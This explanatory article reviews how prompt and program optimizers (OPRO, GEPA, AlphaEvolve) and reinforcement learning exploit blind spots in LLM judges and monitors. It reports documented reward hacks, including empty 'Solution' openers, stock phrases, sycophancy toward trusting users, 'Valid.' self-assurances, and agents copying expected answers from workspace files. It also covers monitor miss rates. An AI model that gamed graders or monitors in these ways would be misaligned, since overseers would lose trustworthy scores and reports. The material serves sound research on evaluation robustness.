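# How much optimization can an LLM judge or monitor withstand?

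## What does it mean to optimize against an LLM judge or monitor?

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now check a lot of work as well as produce it. They grade answers to mathematics problems, rate summaries, review software changes and monitor other AI systems for commands that could do damage. Developers use them for this because human reviewers are slow and expensive, and because much of what needs checking, such as whether a summary is faithful or an explanation is clear, has no mechanical test.

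A developer can run such a check once to find out how good a piece of work is, or put it inside a program that runs it thousands of times and uses each score to decide what to try next. The second use is optimization, and it puts much greater demands on the check. An LLM that makes occasional mistakes is good enough if those mistakes don't affect what it judges next. In an optimization loop they do, because the program keeps whatever scored highest, whether or not the score was deserved.

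### The loop and its vocabulary

Suppose a news site has an LLM summarize its articles. The LLM's instructions, or prompt, start as one line asking for three sentences. A second LLM reads each summary next to its article and scores it out of ten. A third LLM, which can be the same model in another role, sees the prompt and a few summaries with their scores, then writes a new version of the prompt, perhaps one that also asks for the names of the people involved. A program tries the new prompt on the same articles. If the average score goes up, the new prompt replaces the old one and the next round of rewriting starts from it.

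Optimizing against a judge means repeatedly generating candidates, scoring them, selecting among them, and using the selection to generate new ones. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) describes a research version in which one model performs a task under a prompt and another proposes revisions after reading the results and their scores. A revision goes forward only if it raises the average score on the same batch of tasks. The practice is also common outside research. OpenAI, for example, offers developers a tool that automatically rewrites their prompts using sample outputs, annotations and the developers' own automated graders.

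A *grader* here is any learned model whose score or verdict steers a search. Because it learned its standards from examples, nobody has a list of the cases it gets wrong. Graders can be judges or monitors. A *judge* is a language model that scores the quality or correctness of an output, like the one marking the summaries. A *monitor* is a language model that reads another model's actions or reasoning and flags misconduct. A *query* is one candidate that the search submits to the grader.

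The grader's mark is the *proxy score*, which the search maximizes. The news site actually wants good summaries, and the *true score* represents that. It comes from a better check that the search never sees, such as a panel of editors or an answer key. The true score is somewhat idealized. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that in practice it comes from expert review, separately written tests or another imperfect measure, and that a study should state which.

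*Reward hacking* is behaviour that raises the proxy score and lowers the true score. Biddulph and Carroll use the same definition. Wahi also counts the borderline case in which the proxy score rises and the true score stays the same. This case still wastes effort and leaves the developers believing in an improvement that never happened.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) connects the divergence between the two scores to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. The paper attributes the divergence to compression, since a grader reduces truthfulness, tone, relevance and much else to one number. Outputs of very different quality, such as a valid proof and a fabricated argument, can therefore get the same score. If the fabricated argument is easier to produce, optimizing for high scores will tend to produce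 fabricated arguments.

A *blind spot* is a kind of output that the grader passes but that would fail on the true score. The usual statistical name for this error depends on what the grader is meant to detect. Passing bad work is a false positive for a judge, which is meant to detect good work, while missing misconduct is a false negative for a monitor, which is meant to detect misconduct. For a search, the two errors are equivalent because a bad output passes in both cases.

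Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both error rates for a monitor in daily use. Claude Code is an agent, an LLM that runs commands on a programmer's computer, and in auto mode a monitor reviews its riskier commands before they run. The version in that post let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. These false negatives show where the monitor has blind spots. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 commands from ordinary use (the false positives), and the agent has to retry when that happens.

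### Where the loop occurs

In *reinforcement learning*, the candidates are a model's answers and the reward is the grader's score. A training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers originally took the reward from a model trained on human preferences. Wang and colleagues describe the newer practice of replacing human annotators with an AI judge, and note that the reward then has the same blind spots as the judge. Even small experiments use many queries. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on 64 graded answers per step for 150 to 250 steps, or roughly 10,000 to 16,000 queries per run.

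In a *search over prompts or programs*, the weights stay fixed and a piece of text changes, as in the news example. The text is easy to read, but an exploit that gets into a prompt affects every later output. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case from a commercial system for reviewing contracts. One LLM rewrote the system's prompt, and a judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers. The judge relied heavily on certain stock phrases and had failed at least one sound explanation for lacking them. Without being told about these phrases, the rewriting model produced a prompt that made the system use them in every explanation. The pass rate on explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding defective clauses did not change.

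*Repeated attempts after a rejection* are easy to miss as a form of optimization, because nobody involved has to think of them that way. A coding agent submits a change, a reviewing model rejects it and gives reasons, and the agent edits the change and submits it again. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes a strict version in which the agent keeps editing until a reviewer finds no flaws on its first reading and a second model, the critic, agrees at once. This sets a higher bar for the code, but it also lengthens the search, so the final version depends more on what these particular models happen to object to. The procedure also calls for running the program's tests, where they exist, before the change goes in, and the reviewers' opinions cannot influence that check.

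A model that retries can learn a surprising amount from its rejections. In Wahi's contract system, the rewriting model stays in the same conversation across retries, so it sees all the objections to its earlier drafts. Wahi chose this design to help the drafts improve, but says it is also how retries can converge on satisfying the grader instead of doing the task. Auto mode has the same structure, with a monitor in place of the judge. When the monitor blocks a command, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without working around the block. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), decisions return to the human user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This limits the number of rejections an agent can learn from.

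### Two measures of optimization pressure

*Optimization pressure* is how hard a search selects on the proxy score. The simplest measure is the number of queries, which anyone running the grader can count. Each query gives the search another chance to find something the grader overrates. But the count doesn't measure how well the search uses those chances. A thousand random samples and a thousand revisions, each informed by the last, use the same number of queries but may produce very different results.

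The other common measure is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*, which measures how far the system's outputs have moved from those of the starting model. Each output of the optimized system has a ratio between how likely it is now and how likely it was under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average natural logarithm of that ratio over the system's outputs, measured in nats. Zero nats means that nothing has changed. At one nat, an output is typically about 2.7 times as likely as it was at the start. At ten nats, it is about 22,000 times as likely, so the system now routinely writes things that the starting model almost never wrote. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) treats KL divergence as a limit, so the search can raise the proxy score as far as possible while the outputs stay within a set distance of the starting model's.

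One measure of optimization can increase without the others. A long prompt search may use thousands of queries and barely change the outputs, while one new line in a prompt can change every output. For that reason, Wahi warns in *Optimizing the Score* that limiting edits to a prompt does not limit KL divergence.

Distance is also an incomplete measure of optimization, because it leaves out the direction of the shift. Wahi shows this with a toy case of three possible outputs. All three are worthless and equally likely at the start, but the grader wrongly gives one of them full marks. A shift of 0.280 nats that makes the overrated output rarer lowers the average undeserved score from 0.33 to 0.15, while a shift of only 0.013 nats towards that output raises it from 0.33 to 0.40.

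### Accuracy on ordinary answers and on selected ones

Before relying on a judge, a developer will normally test it on a sample of answers and report how often it was right. Suppose the news site's developers collect 10,000 ordinary summaries, and the judge gives 9,900 of them the same mark a careful editor would. Most people would be happy with that 99% accuracy. The other 100 are poor summaries that end with a statement that they cover all the main points of the article. An editor would give them a four. The judge gives them a ten, whatever comes before that statement, and it never gives an honest summary more than a nine.

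Suppose a program now draws several summaries of an article and keeps the one with the highest mark. This simple search method is called *best-of-n* sampling. With ten draws, the program has about a 10% chance of drawing at least one of the bad tens. The chance rises to 63% with 100 draws and above 99% with 500. Whenever the program draws a bad ten, it keeps it. The prompt-rewriting loop may get there sooner, because a model that sees the tens side by side can notice what they share and ask for that closing sentence every time. The site then publishes only summaries that deserve a four. The judge is still right on 99% of ordinary summaries, as it was in the test, but it is wrong on every summary the search delivers.

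The example depends on the bad summaries outranking the honest ones. If the judge had given them an undeserved six, a search for high scores would have passed them over. Wahi notes that a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so optimizing against it does no harm even though every score is wrong. The harm depends on where the errors fall in the ranking, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

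*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the general problem in statistical terms. The developer measures the judge's accuracy on one distribution of answers, but optimization produces a different distribution, where the same accuracy isn't guaranteed.

Real judges have had blind spots as basic as the invented one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) describes training a model with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open LLM, as the judge. The judge was given the correct answer and only had to say whether the model's answer matched. Partway through training, the model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). It had stopped solving problems and was writing empty openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking as correct. The same judge was right 94.3% of the time on VerifyBench, a standard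 test for such judges, yet on a set of olympiad-level problems it accepted the word "Solution" alone as a correct answer in 90.9% of cases. These figures are from 2025, and the model has long since had successors. The strongest commercial judges in the study did better, but OpenAI's o1, which scored 95.7% on VerifyBench, still accepted one of the empty openers 37% of the time on one problem set.

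Wang tracked the error rates of LLM judges while small models trained. The judges were frozen, so any change in their error rates had to come from the answers. At the start of training, a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted 26.5% of the wrong answers from a half-billion-parameter model. After about a hundred steps, it accepted 86% of them. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, the share rose from 16.1% to 47%. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent and nearly right. In one, from a slightly larger model, every step is correct until the last line, which gives the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31 instead of 41.

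Accuracy on fresh problems did not improve in either case. The same small model also made no detectable progress when Wang rewarded it from the answer key, so the lack of improvement is weaker evidence against the judges than it seems. The model's failure to improve does not explain the rise in false acceptances.

A judge can withstand some optimization. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) logged the true correctness of all 25,600 answers that a model with 1.7 billion weights produced during a training run. Although the answers changed as the model trained, the judge ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 96% of the time. Its average reward never rose above the model's true accuracy, and the researchers saw no reward hacking. The result covers only one small model and 25,600 queries to the judge, and a longer run could have gone differently. But unlike a benchmark score, it measures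 the judge's performance on the answers that training actually produced.

How well a benchmark score predicts a grader's performance under optimization seems to depend on the optimization method. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test set for reward models, predict very well how a grader will do in best-of-n sampling. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the grader and the model being trained came from the same family. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on that benchmark was a poor guide to which grader would train the better model, and accuracy on examples from the training set was a much better one. A plausible reason is that best-of-n can only pick among answers the starting model already writes, whereas training can make very rare answers common, and a test set of ordinary answers will contain few of those.

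## How does a language model work as an optimizer?

A loop like the one that improved the news site's prompt is called an *LLM optimizer*, and the model that writes the candidates is called the *proposer*. LLM optimizers differ mainly in what the proposer reads before it writes and in which candidates the loop keeps. Both choices affect how much the search gains from each query.

Most of the well-known systems get exact scores from something like an answer key or a stopwatch. But the loop only needs a score, so an LLM judge can replace the answer key without any other change.

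### OPRO

*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the earliest designs, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting). In OPRO, one language model, the proposer, looked for an instruction that would help another solve school-level word problems. At each step, the proposer received the 20 best instructions so far with their scores, three sample problems with answers, and a request for a new instruction that would score as high as possible. The program sent this prompt eight times to get eight new instructions, tried each on about 260 problems, and recorded the percentage of right answers. Then it updated the list of the best 20 and started again.

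One run began with "Let's solve the problem", which scored 60.5%. By the sixth step, OPRO had found "Let's do the math!", which scored 78.2%. At step 107, it found "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". That instruction scored 80.2% on a separate test set, against 71.8% for "Let's think step by step", a standard human-written instruction of the time.

The history in the prompt made a large difference. Yang and colleagues asked for 50 instructions at once, giving the proposer sample problems and the starting instruction with its score, but no history of later attempts. None of the 50 beat the starting instruction, while OPRO gained almost 18 points with about the same number of attempts. A simpler experiment shows how a model can use such a history. The proposer had to find two hidden numbers, and saw only its earlier guesses and the error for each. When the error fell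 with each guess from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the model most likely to try (8, 4) next. A search like this, which sees only scores or comparisons of candidates and never gradients or the grader's internals, is called *black-box* or *derivative-free optimization*.

OPRO wasted queries by testing every new instruction, however poor, on all 260 problems. A full run of 200 steps could therefore require more than 400,000 scored answers. Each score also gave the proposer little information, because a score of 63 doesn't show what went wrong. Yang and colleagues tried showing the proposer problems that earlier instructions had failed on, but the results were similar.

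### Evolving programs

Computer programs make good candidates too, because a machine can run them and measure the result. FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues presented in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023), combines an LLM with an evolutionary algorithm. Such an algorithm keeps a population of candidates, makes altered copies of the better ones, and repeats the process with the copies that score well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the LLM as the source of variation and calls the scoring function that the user supplies a "fitness function".

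FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines. Its successor at Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), evolves whole files of up to several hundred lines. In each round, the system draws a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs as inspiration. The proposer reads their code and scores, plus any background the user has provided, and returns a list of edits to the parent. The system applies the edits, runs the new program through the user's evaluator, and stores it with its scores. In one example, the prompt contains an earlier image classifier with 79.6% accuracy and the current version with 86.2%. The proposer returns a short argument for a larger network and the lines of code to change.

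For a mathematical problem, the evaluator can be simple. To find the largest graph with some property, for example, the evaluator runs the program to build a graph, checks the property, and returns the graph's size. With evaluators like this, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. For qualities that are hard to put into code, such as a program's simplicity, AlphaEvolve lets users add a separate LLM that grades each program. AlphaEvolve uses these grades alongside the other scores or to discard programs, so a learned grader steers part of the search.

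If the system always chose the top-scoring parent, the population would soon consist of variations on one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes two techniques to counter this. An island model splits the population into groups that evolve separately and occasionally exchange members. MAP-Elites sorts programs into categories by a property such as length and keeps the best in each, so that a promising short program doesn't have to beat a long one that has had more time to improve. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source system that also uses islands, matched or beat the reported results of Google's AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks.

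### GEPA

GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) evolves prompts. Its proposer reads full transcripts as well as scores, and new candidates have to pass a cheap test before they get a thorough one. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, count its cost in *rollouts*. A rollout is one run of the system on one task, including the scoring. The search goes as follows:

1. The candidate pool starts with the original prompt. GEPA runs it on every task in a validation set, typically 100 to 300 tasks, and stores the score for each.
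2. GEPA picks a parent from the pool and runs it on a *minibatch*, a small random sample of training tasks. In the original experiments this was three tasks.
3. The proposer reads the parent prompt, the transcripts and the scores, together with any written feedback from the scorer. It works out which parts of the prompt helped or hurt, and writes a new version. Its instructions tell it to include facts specific to the task and any strategy that seemed to work.
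4. GEPA runs the new prompt on the same three tasks. If the average score hasn't improved, it discards the prompt.
5. If the average has improved, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA runs it on the whole validation set. The proposer never reads the validation tasks.
6. The cycle repeats until the rollouts run out. GEPA then returns the prompt with the highest validation average.

A failed proposal therefore uses six rollouts instead of several hundred. When a system has more than one prompt, such as one for writing a search query and one for answering from the results, GEPA rewrites them one at a time, in rotation. An optional step can combine two candidates that have improved different prompts.

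The choice of parent in step 2 uses the scores on individual tasks. Suppose the news site has three prompts in its pool and four validation articles, with these marks from the judge:

| Prompt | Council meeting | Football match | Court case | Obituary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6.00 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 5.75 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 6.25 |

GEPA considers only prompts that have the best mark on at least one article. It also drops any prompt that another prompt beats on at least one article and at least equals on the rest. The remaining prompts, here A and B, form the *Pareto frontier*. Prompt A has the best mark on three articles, counting the tie, and B on two, so GEPA picks A as the parent with probability 3/5 and B with probability 2/5. Prompt C can't be a parent, although it has the highest average and GEPA would return it if the search ended now.

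The idea is that A and B each do something unusually well, and a rewrite might build on it. On four tasks, this rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 points when GEPA always used the best prompt so far. When the grader is a fallible judge, however, one undeserved top mark on one article can be enough to make a poor prompt a parent.

### A run on competition mathematics

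*Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) records a GEPA run in enough detail to follow every accepted candidate. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved competition problems from MATH-500, and Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the candidates. An ordinary program scored the model's final answers against the answer key. Correctness made up 65% of the validation score, and the rest depended on using a readable format and finishing without an error.

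Candidate 0, the starting prompt, was an instruction to solve the problem and put the final answer in a box. It scored 0.859 on 100 validation problems. The proposer's first rewrite, candidate 1, added rules to output only the box and to give exact values instead of decimals, and it scored 0.8675. Candidate 2 rewrote candidate 1 to specify how to format the letter in a multiple-choice answer and added some reminders about geometry and other topics. It scored 0.9185. Two further proposals failed on their minibatches and never reached validation. Candidate 3 passed and scored 0.912, lower than candidate 2 overall but better on some problems, so it stayed on the Pareto frontier as a possible parent. The budget then ran out, and GEPA returned candidate 2. The search used 445 rollouts, 400 of them to validate these four candidates.

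With the new prompt, the share of exactly matching answers on 250 fresh problems rose from 0.852 to 0.908. Giummarra and colleagues examined every problem whose result changed. Eighteen went from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. In 12 of the 18, the model had run out of tokens before answering under the old prompt but finished under the new one. In the other six, the old answer was mathematically equivalent to the right one, but the scoring program rejected its form (for example, 106 instead of 106°). They found no case in which the new prompt corrected faulty mathematics.

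The 12 completed answers are useful to anyone who wants the problems solved. The six reformatted ones mostly show that the proposer had learned what the scoring program would accept. It learned this after seeing only a few small batches of scored answers, and nobody had planted a flaw for it to find. An LLM judge also has preferences, which a proposer can learn in the same way.

Some of the improvement in validation could have been luck, since GEPA keeps the candidate with the highest of several noisy scores. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the gain expected from luck alone as (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k), where *k* is the number of new candidates, *n* is the number of validation tasks, and σ is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the difference between the chosen candidate's score and the original's. With three candidates, 100 tasks and a σ of 0.231, the expected gain is 0.034, while the actual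 gain was 0.060. A second model, Qwen3.8-27B, improved from 0.828 to 0.904 in a separate run. GEPA helped neither model on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. For Qwen, it returned the original prompt.

### Efficiency compared with reinforcement learning

According to Agrawal and colleagues, GEPA does better than reinforcement learning with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. They tested it against GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. GRPO had 24,000 rollouts for each task. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model. The scores below are percentages on test data.

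| Task | What it involves | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollout budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | finding the documents to check a claim | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | using an outside model without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
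| AIME-2025 | competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |

The factor of 35 comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 rollouts. That is a weak example, because GEPA gained less than two points there and GRPO, the reinforcement learning method, left the model slightly worse than it started. HotpotQA and HoVer are stronger examples, because GEPA gained 20 and 17 points on them with less than a third of GRPO's rollouts. GRPO did better than GEPA on AIME-2025.

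The two methods also received different information. On HotpotQA, for example, GEPA's proposer read a list of the documents that the system had failed to find, while GRPO received only a score. Part of GEPA's advantage may therefore come from the feedback rather than the search. In independent tests by Biddulph and Carroll in three environments, reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the task model as GEPA before it stopped improving, although they report that reinforcement learning performed better.

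These numbers make a query limit a less reassuring way to protect a grader. A limit of 7,500 queries would stop GRPO before it completed a third of its run, but any of the GEPA searches in the table could finish within that limit.

### Differences from classical evolution

A classical evolutionary algorithm changes its candidates at random and relies on selection to find the few useful changes. Random changes to an English sentence or a computer program nearly always break it, so the algorithm needs a large population and many generations. An LLM's rewrites usually remain readable and normally have a reason behind them, so an LLM optimizer needs fewer proposals. Novikov and colleagues report that FunSearch used millions of LLM samples, while AlphaEvolve, with stronger models and more information in its prompts, can manage with thousands. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, GEPA's proposer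 made 17 to 92 calls per run. These systems worked on very different problems, so the numbers are only roughly comparable.

Prompts don't necessarily improve when an LLM mutates them. Yang and colleagues tested EvoPrompt, in which an LLM combines and alters pairs of prompts without seeing their scores or any sample problems. When it started from two generic prompts, accuracy on the word problems fell.

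Selection is still necessary because even a sensible rewrite can fail. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the instruction "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step" scored only 49.4%, even though it blends two instructions that scored 71.8% and 60.5%. Changes that look pointless can also have large effects. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's score to search for additions that would make GPT-5 Mini worse at competition mathematics without contradicting the task. The resulting prompt mixed the formatting instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because GPT-5 Mini copied the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of filling in its answer.

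Each proposal takes a lot of compute because the proposer has to read long transcripts or programs, and the result needs its own rollouts. AlphaEvolve can use around 100 hours of computing time to evaluate a single program. Populations are therefore small, and the MATH-500 run ended with four prompts in its pool.

The costs also affect which models are used for each role. Developers can use the best model available as the proposer because it runs only a few dozen times, but the judge runs thousands of times and has to be cheap. Biddulph and Carroll used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus as proposers and the smaller GPT-5-mini as the judge. In a setup like this, the proposer optimizing for high scores is more capable than the judge assigning them.

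### What the grader returns

The least informative feedback a grader can return is a *pass or fail*. On a single task, this gives the search very little information, because a near miss and a hopeless attempt both fail. Over several tasks, the search can improve the pass rate step by step. GEPA, for example, uses minibatches of three tasks and adds a new prompt that passes two of them to its pool if the parent prompt passed only one.

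A ranking is enough for selection. Best-of-n only requires identifying the best output, and GEPA's minibatch test only checks whether the new prompt did better than its parent. A judge that compares two answers can therefore guide a search without scoring either one. A ranking shows the proposer which attempts to imitate, but not how much better they were. Yang and colleagues ran OPRO with the past instructions in order of quality but without their scores, and it did worse than with the scores. That experiment covered two tasks and models from 2023, so scores might matter less for current proposers.

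A *number* is the most versatile kind of feedback. The proposer can read it, the program can average it over tasks or compare it task by task, as GEPA does, and reinforcement learning can use it directly to update a model's weights.

*Written reasons* show the proposer what to change. Sometimes the proposer has to work out the reasons itself. *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models as Prompt Optimizers* (2024) contrasts OPRO's prompt with that of another optimizer, PE2, which shows the proposer some wrong answers next to the right ones and asks why the current prompt could have led to the mistakes. GEPA can also take reasons from the scorer, such as a compiler's error message or a list of the requirements an answer failed to meet. An LLM judge can write an explanation for any output.

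A judge's reasons help the proposer search for higher scores even when those reasons are bad. If a judge fails a sound answer for lacking a stock phrase, as in Wahi's contract system, and gives that as its reason, the proposer can learn from one rejection to include the phrase. With scores alone, it would have to notice the pattern across several attempts. Withholding the reasons should slow this down but may not prevent it. Biddulph and Carroll gave GEPA written feedback only in their experiments with a teacher model. In the others, the proposer still used transcripts and numerical rewards to find reward hacks, although in most of their experiments Biddulph and Carroll had told it to look for them.

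## What happens when LLM optimizers are scored by LLM judges?

When an LLM optimizer raises a judge's score, the outputs may have improved, the judge may be overrating them, or something may have gone wrong in the *harness*, the ordinary software that runs the tasks, sends the outputs to the grader and records its verdicts. The proxy score looks the same in each case, so telling them apart requires a true score, which few people who run these optimizers have measured.

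### Searches with a known flaw to find

Biddulph and Carroll ran GEPA in three environments where they knew how the proxy score could go wrong. They used three frontier models as proposers, each in separate runs, and a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, did the tasks. Each run was limited to 1,000 scored answers.

*Hinted MMLU* uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge. Half the questions contain a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a block of metadata with an answer field. The proxy score rewards the hinted answer on those questions, while the true score rewards the correct answer on every question.

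In *Targeted Sycophancy*, simulated users ask about delusional ideas, for example that the same black car is watching them from every corner. Notes on earlier conversations show whether the user checks what AI systems say or follows it blindly. For sceptical users, the judge (GPT-5-mini) rewards sensible replies that offer a realistic explanation or suggest talking to a human, but for trusting users it rewards agreement. The true score applies the criteria for sceptical users to everyone.

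In *Word Chain*, the model must connect two words through a chain in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a set phrase. For example, STEP can stand next to GAME because of "step up your game". The model must then list as many reasons as possible why each link might be invalid. GPT-5-mini judges whether the links are valid based on the whole response, and shorter valid chains score higher. The true score is the average of the same judge's score for the chain without the commentary and a mark for including honest self-criticism.

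GEPA generally raised the hacking rate and lowered the true score in these environments. The hacking rate is the share of responses that exploit the flaw when they have the chance. The table shows results for the prompts with the highest proxy scores. It gives a range for Hinted MMLU because Biddulph and Carroll ran that environment separately for six types of hint.

| Environment | Proxy score | True score | Hacking rate |
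|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted MMLU | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Targeted Sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word Chain | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

Only Word Chain tests for a judge's own mistakes. A simple program scores Hinted MMLU by comparing letters, and the judge in Targeted Sycophancy rewards agreement because it is instructed to. The judge in Word Chain is instructed to assess each link fairly, but the model's commentary sways its verdicts. The winning prompt had the model write "Valid." after every link and never express doubt.

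The table lets us estimate roughly how much the model's commentary on its own work raised the proxy score. The hacking rate was 92%, so only 8% of responses received the mark for self-criticism. Since the two marks averaged 0.24, the chains alone must have scored about 0.40. The same judge gave them 0.63 when it could read the commentary, so more than a third of the proxy score came from the model's assurances about its own work.

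Even 0.40 is probably too high. The task defines a set phrase as one whose meaning doesn't follow from its individual words, like "fast food". But the winning prompt recommended connecting words through "the", "in" and "of", with phrases such as "eat the". Another prompt said that ordinary pairs like "The car" were acceptable and scored well. The true score can't reflect this second exploit, because the same judge decides whether a link is valid.

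### Discovery with and without encouragement

All eight prompts behind the table came from runs in which Biddulph and Carroll told the proposer to look for reward hacks. Three of the four GEPA versions they tested included this instruction, along with an assurance that the environment was simulated and nobody would be harmed. They added it because the proposers seemed reluctant to suggest hacks, probably because of their alignment training. In five of the eight runs, they also showed the proposer answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning on the same flawed score.

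Without the instruction, the outcome depended on how visible the flaw was. In Hinted MMLU, where the hint is in the question, the proposers usually found the exploit quickly anyway, and the instruction raised the final proxy score by only 0.06. In each of the other two environments, only one of the nine runs without the instruction reached a hacking rate above 60%. A frontier model that is only trying to raise the score may therefore go 1,000 queries without finding a blind spot.

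Besides being reluctant to hack, the proposers had trouble finding hacks. In Word Chain, telling the proposer to look for them raised the final proxy score by 0.059, which could be chance. Showing it the trained model's answers raised the score by a further 0.177. Reinforcement learning had needed far more calls to the task model than GEPA, but it found behaviour that the proposers could then copy from a few examples. A grader that holds up under a short prompt search may still fail in a long training run, and a short search that starts with examples from that run can then exploit the same flaw.

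### Exploits in plain English

An exploit in a prompt is at least easier to find than one in a model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll had GPT-5 check whether the optimized prompts stated the hack. For the models trained with reinforcement learning, GPT-5 checked their chain of thought instead, the reasoning they write before answering. Biddulph and Carroll counted only cases where the model had hacked. Two human annotators agreed with the LLM judges used for these measurements on 88% of labels.

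Word Chain prompts with high hacking rates stated the exploit 93% of the time when they came from runs with the instruction to look for hacks, and 32% of the time when they came from the one comparable run without it. The trained models' reasoning stated the exploit only 1% of the time. One run is very little evidence, but it suggests that the instruction partly explains why the other prompts stated the exploit so often. Detection also depends on the judge. In Targeted Sycophancy, GPT-5 found the hack in the reasoning of the most frequent hackers in 45% of cases, and Biddulph and Carroll estimate that Claude Opus 5 would have found it in about 75%.

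Once an exploit is visible in a prompt, someone can delete it. Biddulph and Carroll call this *prompt sanitization*, and used Gemini 3 Pro in place of a human editor. One Targeted Sycophancy prompt had separate instructions for trusting and sceptical users. The sanitized version kept only the instruction to give a compassionate, evidence-based reply, and applied it to everyone. Across the environments, sanitization lowered the proxy score, raised the true score and reduced hacking.

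In Word Chain, sanitization worked less well when the editor, Gemini, wasn't told which hack to look for. With a description of the specific hack, Gemini cut the average hacking rate from 47% to 25% and raised the true score from 0.39 to 0.49. With only a general definition of reward hacking, the hacking rate was 43% and the true score was 0.41, barely better than with no sanitization. Gemini didn't recognize an instruction like "Do NOT include critique" as an exploit because it didn't know that every task asked for a critique. In the other two environments, the general definition worked about as well as the specific description.

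Sanitized prompts can also keep traces of an exploit. One still described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script", which made the model copy the answer from a fake grading script more often. A sanitized Word Chain prompt still recommended linking words through "the" and "of", because nobody had listed that as a hack.

### Flaws that nobody planted

In commercial use, nobody knows the flaws in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* lists eleven kinds of failure that Wahi saw over several months of running prompt optimization on ten sets of test cases. Nine sets involved legal and commercial documents, and one involved ratings of code quality.

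Some of the failures came from the judges themselves. The contract judge relied on stock phrases, and the code judge was consistently lenient. It gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that never released the memory it used and would eventually crash, while a human expert gave the program 1. In another case it praised code for "defensive" error handling when the code silently discarded every error. An optimizer can learn a consistent preference like this, unlike random mistakes, which follow no stable pattern.

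An LLM reviewer also wrongly approved six prompt rewrites that lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The reviewer could read the new wording but had no way of knowing its effect on the pass rate. The loop caught these mistakes by rerunning the tests.

An optimizer was rewriting the code judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose with no ratings in it, and the harness recorded a 3 for every quality without reporting an error. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's original scores, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The program chose the empty prompt as the winner, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

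A much larger false gain came from files left in the agents' workspace. In early tests, the agents could read the results of previous evaluations, including the expected answers, and they copied the answer for the current case. On a set of 47 contract cases, these runs scored 100%, while the same system scored 68.1% (32 cases) in a clean workspace without tools. Five other sets showed the same pattern, and scores without copying ranged from 35.3% to 88.9% across all six. A perfect judge would also have been fooled, because the copied answers matched the expected ones.

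The cheating was exposed by another error, which made one of the 47 cases require the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a fatal contract violation. An agent that did the analysis honestly would not report this, but the runs that copied answers passed the case. Wahi now deliberately includes impossible cases as one of several checks on the loop.

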